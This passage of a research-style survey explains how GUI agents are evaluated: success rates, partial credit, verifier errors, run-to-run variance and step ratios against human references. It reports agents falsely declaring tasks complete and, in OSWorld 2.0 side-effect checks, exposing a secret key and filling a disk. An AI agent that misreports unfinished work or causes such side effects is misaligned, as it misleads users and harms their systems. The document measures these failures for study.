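# Measuring GUI agents by success, steps, time and token cost together

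## How a GUI agent works and what a test run records

A GUI agent is a system in which a language model reads a screen and operates software to carry out a user's instruction. GUI stands for graphical user interface, meaning the windows, buttons and menus through which most people use a computer or phone. The user types something like "add up the sales column and put a copy of the file in the Backup folder", and the agent does the clicking and typing. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chatbot that can recommend coffee beans with a phone agent that can open an app and order a latte.

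Before language models existed, companies already used scripts that clicked through software to test apps and automate repetitive office work. A script repeats a fixed sequence, so it may fail as soon as an update moves a button. Another kind of agent bypasses the screen and sends commands through an application programming interface (API), a channel that one program opens for others, but this works only where such a channel exists. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* that GUI agents have wider reach because most applications have a screen interface, which an agent can operate without access to their internals. In practice, the two kinds of agent now overlap. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the AI company's developer documentation for screen control with its Claude models, lists a command line and a text editor among the tools that Claude typically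 uses alongside the mouse and keyboard.

### The loop

Every GUI agent runs some version of the same loop. A program captures the current screen and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a given pixel. The program carries out the action and captures the new screen for the next call. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used desktop benchmark, repeats this loop until the model signals that it has finished or that the task is infeasible, or until the run reaches a maximum number of steps.

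The observation is usually a screenshot. OSWorld can also supply an accessibility tree, the kind of structured text listing of on-screen elements that screen readers for blind users rely on. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) offers both on an emulated phone.

Xie and colleagues model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes every file, window and setting. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, and a transition function gives the next state, $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$. "Partially observable" means that $o_t$ shows only some of $s_t$. A screenshot may not show whether a file on disk matches the one in the window, or what is behind a dialog box, so an agent sometimes has to take actions just to find out.

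The model doesn't control the computer directly. A program called the harness supplies observations, keeps the history and executes actions. When the model requests a left click at certain coordinates, the harness turns the request into a real mouse event and returns the result. The harness also determines how much of the history the model receives. Some harnesses might keep everything, but Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, a platform for timing GUI agents, describe one for the Kimi K3 model that keeps the current screenshot and the two before it and condenses older turns into text.

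In the simplest design, each model call produces one action. Many current agents return several at once, such as clicking the search field, typing the query and taking a screenshot. Anthropic calls this a batch action and tells developers to run the operations in order and stop at the first failure, because later operations can depend on earlier ones. In this example, the typed text goes to whatever the click selected.

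Batching makes it necessary to count actions and turns separately. An action is one operation on the device, such as a click, a swipe, a typed string or a programmatic call. A turn is one round of observing the screen, calling the model and acting, and it may contain several actions. The word "step" can refer to either unit, depending on the benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues count a click, a typed string and the Enter key as three actions, which make one step if sent in one request and three steps if sent one at a time. In the original OSWorld, a step is one action, but an action there is a piece of Python code that can contain a loop, so a single step can include many operations.

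### What a benchmark adds

Testing an agent requires a defined starting point and a way to judge its work. Aggarwal and colleagues write a task as $x = (E, s^0, p, V)$, consisting of an environment $E$, a starting state $s^0$, an instruction $p$ and a verifier $V$. An attempt produces a final state $s^T$ and a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of observations, model outputs and actions. The verifier uses both to compute the score, $r = V(\tau, s^T)$.

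The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the task. If the task is to send a text message to a certain number, the AndroidWorld verifier checks the phone's message database for that number and text, regardless of how the message got there. Verifiers can also be wrong, which the next section covers.

The step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent may take before the benchmark stops the attempt. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 in their 2024 experiments. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor by XLANG Lab and collaborators with much longer tasks, allows up to 500. It counts each turn as a step, and a turn may contain several calls when batching is on. Some evaluations also limit time. Aggarwal and colleagues set a deadline of 11 hours per task. Attempts can also end by accident. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists an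 application crash among the ways an OSWorld attempt may end, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues retry an attempt when their infrastructure fails.

Another setting, reasoning effort, belongs to the model itself. Many models produce reasoning before they answer, and this setting controls how much. The levels are typically named low, medium, high and max.

A benchmark therefore measures a configuration, meaning a model together with its harness, reasoning effort and limits. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, compare six configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using two harnesses at three levels of effort. A figure for Luna's average time per task is ambiguous without the configuration that produced it.

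### Tokens

Language models process text as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. They also convert images into tokens, so every screenshot adds to the count. Providers bill by the token, and three kinds matter for a GUI agent.

Fresh input is material that the model processes for the first time: the instruction, the tool descriptions and the latest screenshot. The model starts afresh with each call, so the harness resends the earlier history every time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how the provider can reuse the beginning of the input if it has already processed it, and this reused part is the cached input. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* requires the repeated text and images to be identical, so a harness that trims old screenshots sends fewer tokens but may lose some of the benefit of caching.

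Output is everything the model generates, including reasoning that the user may never see. Input, cached and output tokens are priced differently, so a single total of tokens used isn't enough to work out what a run cost. Anthropic, for example, charges a tenth of the ordinary input rate for reading cached tokens, and on most models output costs several times more than input.

### One task as a log

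The following log is an example with invented numbers. The instruction is "Add a total under column B of sales.xlsx on the desktop, then put a copy of the file in the Backup folder." The tool descriptions and the instruction together take 2,000 tokens, and each screenshot takes 1,500. The harness keeps the whole history, and the cache covers all the input from the previous call.

| Turn | Screen | What the agent does | Actions | Seconds | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
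|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desktop with file icon | Double-clicks the icon | 1 | 6 | 3,500 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | Spreadsheet open | Clicks a cell, types the sum formula, presses Enter | 3 | 9 | 1,600 | 3,500 | 200 |
| 3 | Total in column C by mistake | Presses Ctrl+Z, clicks the right cell, types the formula, presses Enter | 4 | 11 | 1,700 | 5,100 | 300 |
| 4 | Total in column B | Presses Ctrl+S | 1 | 6 | 1,800 | 6,800 | 100 |
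| 5 | Dialog about the file format | Clicks "Keep", runs a shell command that copies the file | 2 | 9 | 1,600 | 8,600 | 200 |
| 6 | Spreadsheet, dialog gone | Reports that the task is done | 0 | 4 | 1,700 | 10,200 | 100 |
| Total | | | 11 | 45 | 11,900 | 34,200 | 1,000 |

After turn 6, the verifier opens the copy in the Backup folder, finds the correct total in the correct cell, and records a success. Many leaderboards would report only this outcome from the run.

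The agent performed 11 actions in 6 turns. Ten were screen actions and one was a programmatic call, the shell command. This command is a shortcut because it replaces several screen actions: opening the file manager, finding the file, copying it, moving to another folder and pasting. The number of steps depends on what the benchmark counts. It would be 11 if the benchmark counts actions, 6 if it counts model responses, and 5 if it counts only responses that request actions, since turn 6 changed nothing on the computer.

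The task time is 45 seconds under the convention of Aggarwal and colleagues, who measure from when the agent receives the instruction until it terminates or reaches a limit. This excludes the time spent preparing the machine beforehand and running the verifier afterwards.

The model generated only 1,000 tokens and read 46,100, most of them from the cache. The count in the cached column grows with every turn because each call includes the content of all earlier calls, which makes long tasks expensive.

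The misplaced click in turn 2 did not change the agent's success score. It added a turn, four actions and 11 seconds to the run, and every later call included the mistake in its history.

### Interactive tests and static datasets

The log could exist only because the agent worked on a live computer that responded to its actions, as agents do in interactive benchmarks. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, that use everyday programs such as a browser, a mail client and an office suite. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and can change midway, for instance when a new email arrives.

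AndroidWorld has 116 phone tasks in 20 apps and changes details such as names and dates on each run. It now leaves the best agents little room to improve, as *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) counts five systems at 100% on its public leaderboard. Harder successors have appeared, including *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has 201 tasks, many of which involve more than one app, and lets the agent question a simulated user or call outside tools as well as tap the screen.

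Static datasets, such as Mind2Web for websites and Android in the Wild and AndroidControl for phones, instead consist of recorded human demonstrations. The model receives one screen from a recording and predicts the next action, and evaluators commonly compare this prediction with what the person did. Nobody has to run a phone for this, and the datasets can cover many apps. Rawles and colleagues list 833 apps for AndroidControl and 20 for their own benchmark. They also accept that such scores correlate with performance in real use.

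They object that matching can mislead, because a task often has several correct routes, live software doesn't always behave the same way twice, and an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. Xie and colleagues similarly complain that such datasets assume one solution and mark the others wrong. In the log above, the shell command in turn 5 would count as an error if the person in the recording had used the file manager. Turn 3 could not occur at all, because after a wrong prediction the dataset presents the next recorded screen, where the total is already in column B. *OpenMobile* (2026) excludes static datasets from its evaluation, citing their inability to test error recovery and the noise in their annotations.

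Only an interactive test can measure efficiency over a whole task, because it lets the agent's own mistakes, detours and shortcuts lengthen or shorten the run. A static dataset can show how many seconds and tokens a model uses on one prediction, but the total for a task also depends on how many calls the agent makes and how much history each call includes. In a static dataset, the person who made the recording has already fixed the number of screens, so a model that would wander for forty turns gets the same sequence as one that would finish in six.

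A test run yields several measures, and no one can rank agents by all of them at once. Suppose a second hypothetical agent receives the spreadsheet task. It reasons at length, writes one script that edits the file and copies it, and passes the same verifier after two turns and a single action. The run takes 70 seconds and generates 5,000 tokens. Both agents succeeded, but the second took far fewer actions, was slower and generated five times as much output. Which of these quantities should decide which agent is better?

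## What the success rate measures and misses

Most leaderboards rank agents by the success rate, the share of tasks that the verifier counts as fully completed. If $y_i$ is 1 when the agent passes task $i$ and 0 when it fails, the success rate over $N$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Success rate is a sensible metric to start with because an agent that fails is useless however fast or cheap it is, and the percentage of tasks finished is easy to understand. But each $y_i$ records only whether a long attempt succeeded or failed, and the verifier that decides this makes mistakes.

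### Full completion and partial credit

A partial score replaces $y_i$ with a credit $c_i$ between 0 and 1. Task writers split the task into weighted checkpoints, and $c_i$ is the total weight of those the agent passes. The spreadsheet task in the previous section might have two equally weighted checkpoints: a correct total in column B and a copy of the file in the Backup folder. An agent that added the total but didn't make the copy would get 0 under binary scoring and 0.5 under partial scoring. Full success requires $c_i = 1$, so an agent's success rate can't exceed its partial score on the same attempts.

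On short tasks, the partial score and the full completion rate are close. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on 50 OSWorld tasks, it earned a partial score of 90.8% and fully completed 87.2%.

*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on long workflows. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, collecting receipts from a mailbox, matching them with bank charges and finding the employee's details in an old report. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask a simulated user. The benchmark hosts its own copies of 31 web services, including the mailbox and the bank, so that every attempt starts from the same state. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The verifier applies them to the final state of the computer, so the agent can do the work in any order. Code performs most of the checks, while a language model judges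 matters such as whether an email suits its context. Those judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

The table gives results from June 2026 with a budget of 500 steps and each model at its highest reasoning effort.

| Configuration | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 49.5% |
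| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per turn | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | 8.3% | 41.5% |

With batching, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit, but Opus finished about 20 tasks, compared with GPT-5.5's 14. Batching raised Opus 4.7's completion rate by more than four points but did not change its partial score, so anyone looking only at partial credit would conclude that batching made no difference.

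Two agents can reach the same average score in different ways. In an analysis of one run per model, *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. Since their overall averages were nearly equal, Opus must have averaged higher on the tasks where it scored above zero.

Longer tasks widen the gap between the partial score and the success rate. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent passes each of 27 checkpoints with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It earns a partial score of 95% but completes only $0.95^{27} \approx 25\%$ of its tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of its tasks with a partial score of 55%, for which the same formula predicts almost none, so its passes must cluster in certain tasks. Completion rates were still much lower on long workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the workflows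 that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

Whether full completion or partial credit is the more useful measure depends on the work. A finance department will probably send back an expense claim with one receipt missing, so credit for the other 26 checkpoints is little use to the employee. A half-edited video, however, may still save someone an hour. *OSWorld 2.0* treats full completion as its main measure, which suits tasks that end in a submission. Partial credit is more informative when nearly every agent fails, because it separates an agent that almost finished from one that never got started. But a partial score also depends on the checkpoint weights, which the task's writers set by judgment.

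Later models have scored higher. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues reported 76.9% for GPT-6 Astra at its xhigh effort setting and 60.2% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the other models. These are partial scores on a subset of 52 tasks, so they should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though only loosely because the task sets differ. Comparing 76.9% with the 20.6% completion rate would more than double the apparent progress.

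### When the verifier is wrong

Whoever writes a verifier has to anticipate every acceptable result and exclude every unacceptable one. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the verifier checks only the waypoints, a driving route will pass. A rigid check can also reject good work over a harmless difference in formatting. To find both kinds of fault, *OSWorld 2.0* generated unit tests for each task, had two people complete it, and inspected attempts by several strong agents. It then revised or removed the tasks that caused trouble.

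*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how often verifiers reject good work, using 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models independently judged every trajectory from the screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

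They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected it. The other seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks that the agent could not complete. Another five trajectories didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

The faults varied with the way each benchmark checks its tasks. On WebArena, which uses self-hosted websites, the verifier had rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 cases. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts requested. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, and 5 of its 23 failures were broken tasks, such as a restaurant search that hit a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. OSWorld had eight wrongly rejected attempts and two broken tasks among 57. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery level on a virtual machine with no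 battery. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which checks database records in office software. With so few cases per benchmark, these differences are only suggestive.

The effect on a published score depends on how many failures there are to correct. If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, its corrected success rate would be

$$\mathrm{SR}' = \mathrm{SR} + 0.107\,(1 - \mathrm{SR})$$

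An agent at 20% would rise to 28.6%, and one at 80% to 82.1%. This correction is incomplete because Dong and colleagues sampled no recorded successes, so they could not estimate how many passes were undeserved. Correcting those would lower the scores. The error rate also probably differs between agents, since a verifier written with one route in mind may wrongly fail more runs by an agent that takes another.

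### Scores near the ceiling

Human testers completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a revised version of the benchmark, and by August 7, 2026 it had 15 entries above that score. The first entry to pass it, in December 2025, reached 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. The top entry is now Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that can also write code, at 90.2%. The best model without such additions is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. OpenAI's specialized computer-use model scored 31.3% in July 2025.

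The human figure is a rough reference, because it comes from the original tasks. People might also do better on the revised ones.

The success rate is less useful for telling agents apart when their scores approach the maximum. On the 50 OSWorld tasks used by Aggarwal and colleagues, the highest score among 56 configurations was 91.6%, and models from three companies reached it: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their cost per task differed more than sixfold. The few tasks still missing from a perfect score may be faulty. In five runs, GPT-6 Astra at low effort never got full credit on six of the tasks.

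Verifier errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails every agent on 2 tasks out of 100. Those two tasks are 4% of the failures for an agent that fails 50 tasks, but 20% for an agent that fails 10. A developer who tries to remove the last failures may fit the agent to the verifier's mistakes.

### How much a score moves by chance

Suppose an agent completes 20% of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. If those tasks are a random sample of the work it might receive, the standard error of the success rate is

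$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{108}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 12.5% to 27.5%. The gap of 5.2 points between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is then only about one standard error of the difference, and so is the apparent gain from batching. Neither result is secure on these totals.

The two agents attempted the same tasks, however, and this permits a sharper test. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use McNemar's test to compare settings. It ignores the tasks on which the two sides agree. If one agent alone solves $b$ tasks and the other alone solves $c$, the statistic is

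$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A lead of six tasks could come from 6 against 0, which gives 6.0, or from 14 against 8, which gives 1.6. The first would be decent evidence of a real difference and the second would not, so a careful comparison needs the result for each task as well as the total.

Repeating the same tasks produces a different and often smaller kind of variation. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks and got a mean score of 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. Each task is worth two points, so the whole spread came from two tasks that failed in a single run, while the other 48 earned the same credit every time. The standard deviation reflects only this variation between runs and leaves out the uncertainty about how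 Astra would do on 50 other tasks. For that, the formula above gives a standard error of 4.7 points at Astra's completion rate of 87.2%.

Earlier agents were much less steady. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues distinguish Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, from Pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For a task with $c_x$ successes in $n$ runs, they estimate the second as

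$$\text{Pass}^\wedge k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\binom{c_x}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over tasks. Agent S3, a framework running GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single attempts and solved 61.2% of tasks three times out of three. If every task had been an independent 70% gamble, the second figure would have been about 35%. Most tasks were therefore ones that Sonnet nearly always passed or nearly always failed, with an unreliable group in between.

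Randomness in the model's output explains only part of this unreliability. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed that randomness, two smaller models became more reliable and a third became less so. Rewriting the instructions to specify what counted as success gave more consistent gains, raising the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts from 45.4% to 57.6%. The clarifications came from the evaluation scripts, which suggests that some of the unreliability came from agents guessing at requirements the instructions left out.

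A user also wants an agent to cope with a different language or a dark theme. Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, test this on 20 phone tasks. Each appears in its original form, with the instruction in Chinese, with the instruction reworded, in a dark theme and on a tablet. Their stability pass rate counts a task only if the agent completes all five versions:

$$\mathrm{SPR} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\,\prod_{k=1}^{5} y_{jk}$$

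Here $y_{jk}$ is 1 if the agent completes version $k$ of task $j$ and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the product for that task 0. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro to plan and a smaller model to carry out the plan, scored 15% on stability. GPT-5.1 in the same arrangement scored 5%, although it did better on the original tasks, with 40% against 35%.

That reversal rests on very few tasks. GPT-5.1 led eight tasks to seven on the originals and trailed one to three on stability. The stability measure also combines two causes of failure, since an agent may fail the dark-theme version because of the theme or because it would have failed a second attempt at the original too. The low rates are still informative, at least about models of that generation. Six of the nine agents completed at least one version of several tasks but did not complete all five versions of any task, which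 an ordinary success rate would not show.

Results for training methods also vary from one training run to the next. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct specific mistakes, and repeated the training with different data and random seeds. In the hardest case, the agent had to click a filter it had overlooked. Across five training runs, it learned to do so on between 0% and 86% of the relevant screens. In an earlier draft, they had concluded from one unlucky outcome that training couldn't fix the problem.

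Sahu and Pandey then tested how such variation would affect the gains other researchers publish. With a spread like theirs, a true improvement of 7.7 points would appear as a decline in 33–44% of single-run comparisons. This stress test used the variation from their hardest case, and it is weak evidence about comparisons between finished models. Evaluating the same trained model again on the same recorded screens added almost no variation, but results on complete tasks were less predictable. Identical configurations succeeded in five attempts out of five and then in none, because the server was reloading the model before each attempt.

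Few leaderboard entries let a reader judge how much the success rate varies between runs. Most of the results that Yutori lists come from one run. The table gives their standard deviation as 0.0, but a single run has no measurable spread. H Company's Holo3 is one exception, and its 80.4% is an average over two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

### How the attempt ended

An agent has to decide for itself when to stop. The smartphone benchmark *SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) defines two ways to get this wrong. Premature termination means the agent declares the task complete when it isn't. Overdue termination means the agent completes the task but continues until it reaches the step limit. The premature rate is a share of the attempts that the agent declared complete, and the overdue rate is a share of the attempts that reached the limit, so the two have different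 denominators.

These are their 2024 results on 150 English tasks, each within a single app. All four agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Success rate | Declared complete | Premature rate | Hit step limit | Overdue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 64.0% | 84.7% | 0.244 | 15.3% | 0 |
| T3A | 48.7% | 70.7% | 0.368 | 29.3% | 0.136 |
| SeeAct | 39.3% | 20.0% | 0.100 | 77.3% | 0.276 |
| MobileAgent | 38.7% | 36.7% | 0.109 | 63.3% | 0.095 |

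Chen and colleagues see a trade-off between stopping too early and stopping too late. SeeAct was cautious about declaring success and had the lowest premature rate of the working agents, but the highest overdue rate. Its shares work out to 30 tasks declared complete, three of them wrongly, and 116 that hit the step limit, 32 of which were already done. It therefore never declared completion on more than half of its 59 successes. M3A had no overdue attempts, but it wrongly declared 31 tasks complete, about a fifth of its attempts.

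The trade-off between the two errors is only a tendency, since MobileAgent had low rates of both and T3A did worse than MobileAgent on each. A language model also helped decide which tasks counted as successes. It agreed with human judges well but imperfectly, with an F1 score (which combines missed successes and false ones) of 0.926 on English single-app tasks.

An agent that stops too early may leave the user believing that a message was sent or a booking made when it wasn't. Continuing after the task is done wastes time and money and can undo correct work. In a more recent example, the agent that Sahu and Pandey tested on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr sometimes placed the correct order, failed to notice, and placed another. Training fixed this on 97% of the relevant screens, but with few training examples it also made the agent stop too early on some unfinished tasks. Sahu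 and Pandey addressed this by having a second model confirm that the task was complete before accepting the agent's decision to stop.

Even an attempt that ends at the right moment can cause damage that the success rate doesn't measure. *OSWorld 2.0* checks some tasks for side effects and reports them separately from the score. In one attempt, the agent uploaded a code repository as instructed, exposing a secret access key stored in one of the files. In another, the agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

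## Counting steps and comparing them with a human's

The misplaced total in the spreadsheet log from the first section raised the agent's step count from 7 to 11 but didn't affect the success rate.

The simplest measure is the average number of steps per task. If an agent takes $a_i$ steps on task $i$, its mean steps over $N$ tasks are

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

An average of 15 steps is hard to judge without knowing how many steps the tasks need. Many benchmarks therefore also record reference steps, $h_i$, the number of steps in a human demonstration. The mean step ratio divides one by the other on each task and then averages:

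$$\mathrm{MSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{h_i}$$

A ratio of 1 means the agent took as many steps as the person, and a lower ratio means the agent was more efficient. If a person adds up the spreadsheet by the same route but without the slip, the agent's ratio is 11/7, or about 1.6, in actions and 6/5, or 1.2, in turns.

Another version averages only over the tasks that the agent completed. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as before, the mean step ratio on successful tasks is

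$$\mathrm{MSRS} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, a_i/h_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

*MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a phone benchmark of 139 tasks, defines all three measures. *SPA-BENCH* (Chen and colleagues) uses only the ratio on successes.

Averaging the step ratios gives every task equal weight, whatever its length. Suppose an agent takes 6 steps on a task that took a person 2, and 20 steps on a task that took the person 20. The ratios are 3 and 1, so their mean is 2. Dividing the agent's total by the person's total gives 26/22, or about 1.2, because the longer task counts for more. Someone who wants to estimate how many steps a day's work will take needs the ratio of totals.

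### Where the reference comes from

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) provides a human reference for OSWorld. Two computer science graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the benchmark's 369 tasks. Most tasks come with a source, such as a forum answer about a browser setting, and the students translated its instructions into actions that OSWorld allows. Where the source was missing or unclear, they identified the steps themselves. Each checked the other's work, and the team performed the final sequences on the virtual machine to confirm that they passed. The students could use keyboard shortcuts. They avoided scripts outside operating-system tasks unless the source mentioned one, since a typical user wouldn't write one.

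Every task has two reference trajectories. The single-action trajectory counts each action as a step. The grouped-action trajectory combines actions that a person could perform correctly from the same screenshot, and counts each group as one step. For example, clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column counts as three steps in the first trajectory but one in the second, because everything needed is already on the screen.

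| Application | Single actions | Grouped actions |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The count for Calc falls by two thirds because most of the work stays on one sheet. It falls least for Chrome because a click in a browser often opens a page that the person has to see before continuing.

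An agent's actions should be compared with the single-action reference, and its turns with the grouped one. Mixing them up can reverse the conclusion. An agent that finishes an average Calc task in 9 turns has a ratio of 0.7 to the single-action reference, which looks better than human. Its ratio to the grouped reference is 2, which means it looked at the screen twice as often as necessary.

Abhyankar and colleagues applied these references to published runs by 16 agents, and their main finding was that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Those figures come from dividing the top agent's success rate (41.4%) by its results on a combined measure, the Weighted Efficiency Score (15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped ones), so they aren't step ratios as defined above. The score also falls when an agent spends many steps on tasks it fails, so some of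 the apparent excess comes from failures.

Other benchmarks choose their reference differently:

- Zhao and colleagues had three experienced phone users do each task through the screen alone, and kept the lowest count.
- Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, a set of short tasks on web page controls, had one person do each task twice and kept the shorter attempt.
- Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025), in *UI-CUBE*, a benchmark of business software from the automation company UiPath, used people who had never seen the applications.
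- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileBench-OL*, which covers Chinese phone apps, recorded a demonstration and removed loading screens, advertisements and permission requests.

The same run could therefore have a ratio above 1 against the best of three experts and below 1 against a newcomer. Even a careful demonstration may not be the shortest. In an example from Wu and colleagues, finding customer service in the video app Bilibili takes 4 steps through the Help Center, but people who don't realize that may take 7 through the settings.

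Guan and colleagues checked how much the choice of person matters by asking two more people to perform 278 of their tasks. Each person took on average 1.05 times as many actions as the median of the others, while agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times the human count on the tasks they solved. On short tasks like these, with a median of two steps, the difference between people is small compared with the difference between people and agents. Longer tasks leave more room for people to take different routes.

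### Short runs that fail

An agent can lower its mean steps by stopping before it finishes a task. Zhao and colleagues tested several phone agents that all used Gemini 2.5 Pro. MobileAgent-E had the lowest mean of any agent in the comparison, at 4.8 steps per task, compared with 12.1 for the human reference and 16.7 for another agent, M3A. But it completed only 25.9% of the tasks, about half of M3A's 50.3%.

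Quick successes can't account for MobileAgent-E's average of 4.8 steps. Even if its successful runs had taken no steps, its failed runs, which were 74.1% of the total, would have averaged at most 6.5 steps (4.8/0.741). That is about half of what a person needs for an average task, so many of the failures must have ended early. We can't tell from the average whether the agent gave up, crashed or wrongly declared success.

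The mean step ratio over all tasks has the same weakness. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of the tasks, with an average ratio of $r_s$ on its successes and $r_f$ on its failures, then

$$\mathrm{MSR} = p\,r_s + (1-p)\,r_f$$

Suppose three agents each complete 60% of the tasks and average 1.4 times the reference steps on those tasks. The first gives up on failed tasks after a fifth of the reference steps, so its overall ratio is 0.92. The second keeps trying until it reaches a limit of three times the reference steps, and its ratio is 2.04. The third also continues to its limit, which is five times the reference steps, and its ratio is 2.84. The agents have the same success rate and are equally direct when they succeed, so their ratios differ only because of how they end failed tasks and the step limit the benchmark's designers chose.

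Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real runs. They tested 12 agents on physical phones with 1,080 tasks in 80 apps, and limited each attempt to three times the number of reference steps. One subset has 60 tasks of at least 20 reference steps each, such as searching for four novels in turn and following their authors. The table shows some results for that subset. A false finish is a premature termination, counted here as a share of all attempts.

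| Agent | Success rate | False finishes | Step ratio, all tasks | Step ratio, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 1.7% | 95.0% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| M3A | 3.3% | 50.0% | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 1.7% | 13.3% | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 25.0% | 2.11 | 1.31 |

T3A had the lowest all-task ratio of the 12 agents because it stopped after about half the necessary steps and reported success. UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest, so a ranking by this ratio would put it last, even though it completed nine tasks and no other agent completed more than two.

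False finishes don't always make a run short. Mobile-Agent-V2 finished falsely as often as T3A, but typically after about as many steps as the task required. Runs can also end early in other ways. Another agent, Qwen2.5-VL, neither completed the task nor declared it complete on 72% of the long tasks. Its overall ratio was 0.82, but would have been at least 2.15 if all those runs had reached the step limit.

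Averaging only over successful tasks keeps an agent from improving its ratio by quitting early, but it leaves a smaller sample. T3A's ratio of 0.29 comes from a single task, and M3A's 0.98 from two.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. Chen and colleagues count an attempt as successful even if the agent keeps acting after finishing the task, which they call overdue termination. SeeAct did this in more than half of its successful attempts, and the extra steps all count toward its ratio. Wu and colleagues accept only attempts that the agent itself ends, so in their benchmark the same behavior would lower SeeAct's success rate without affecting its ratio on successes.

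### Harder tasks in the average

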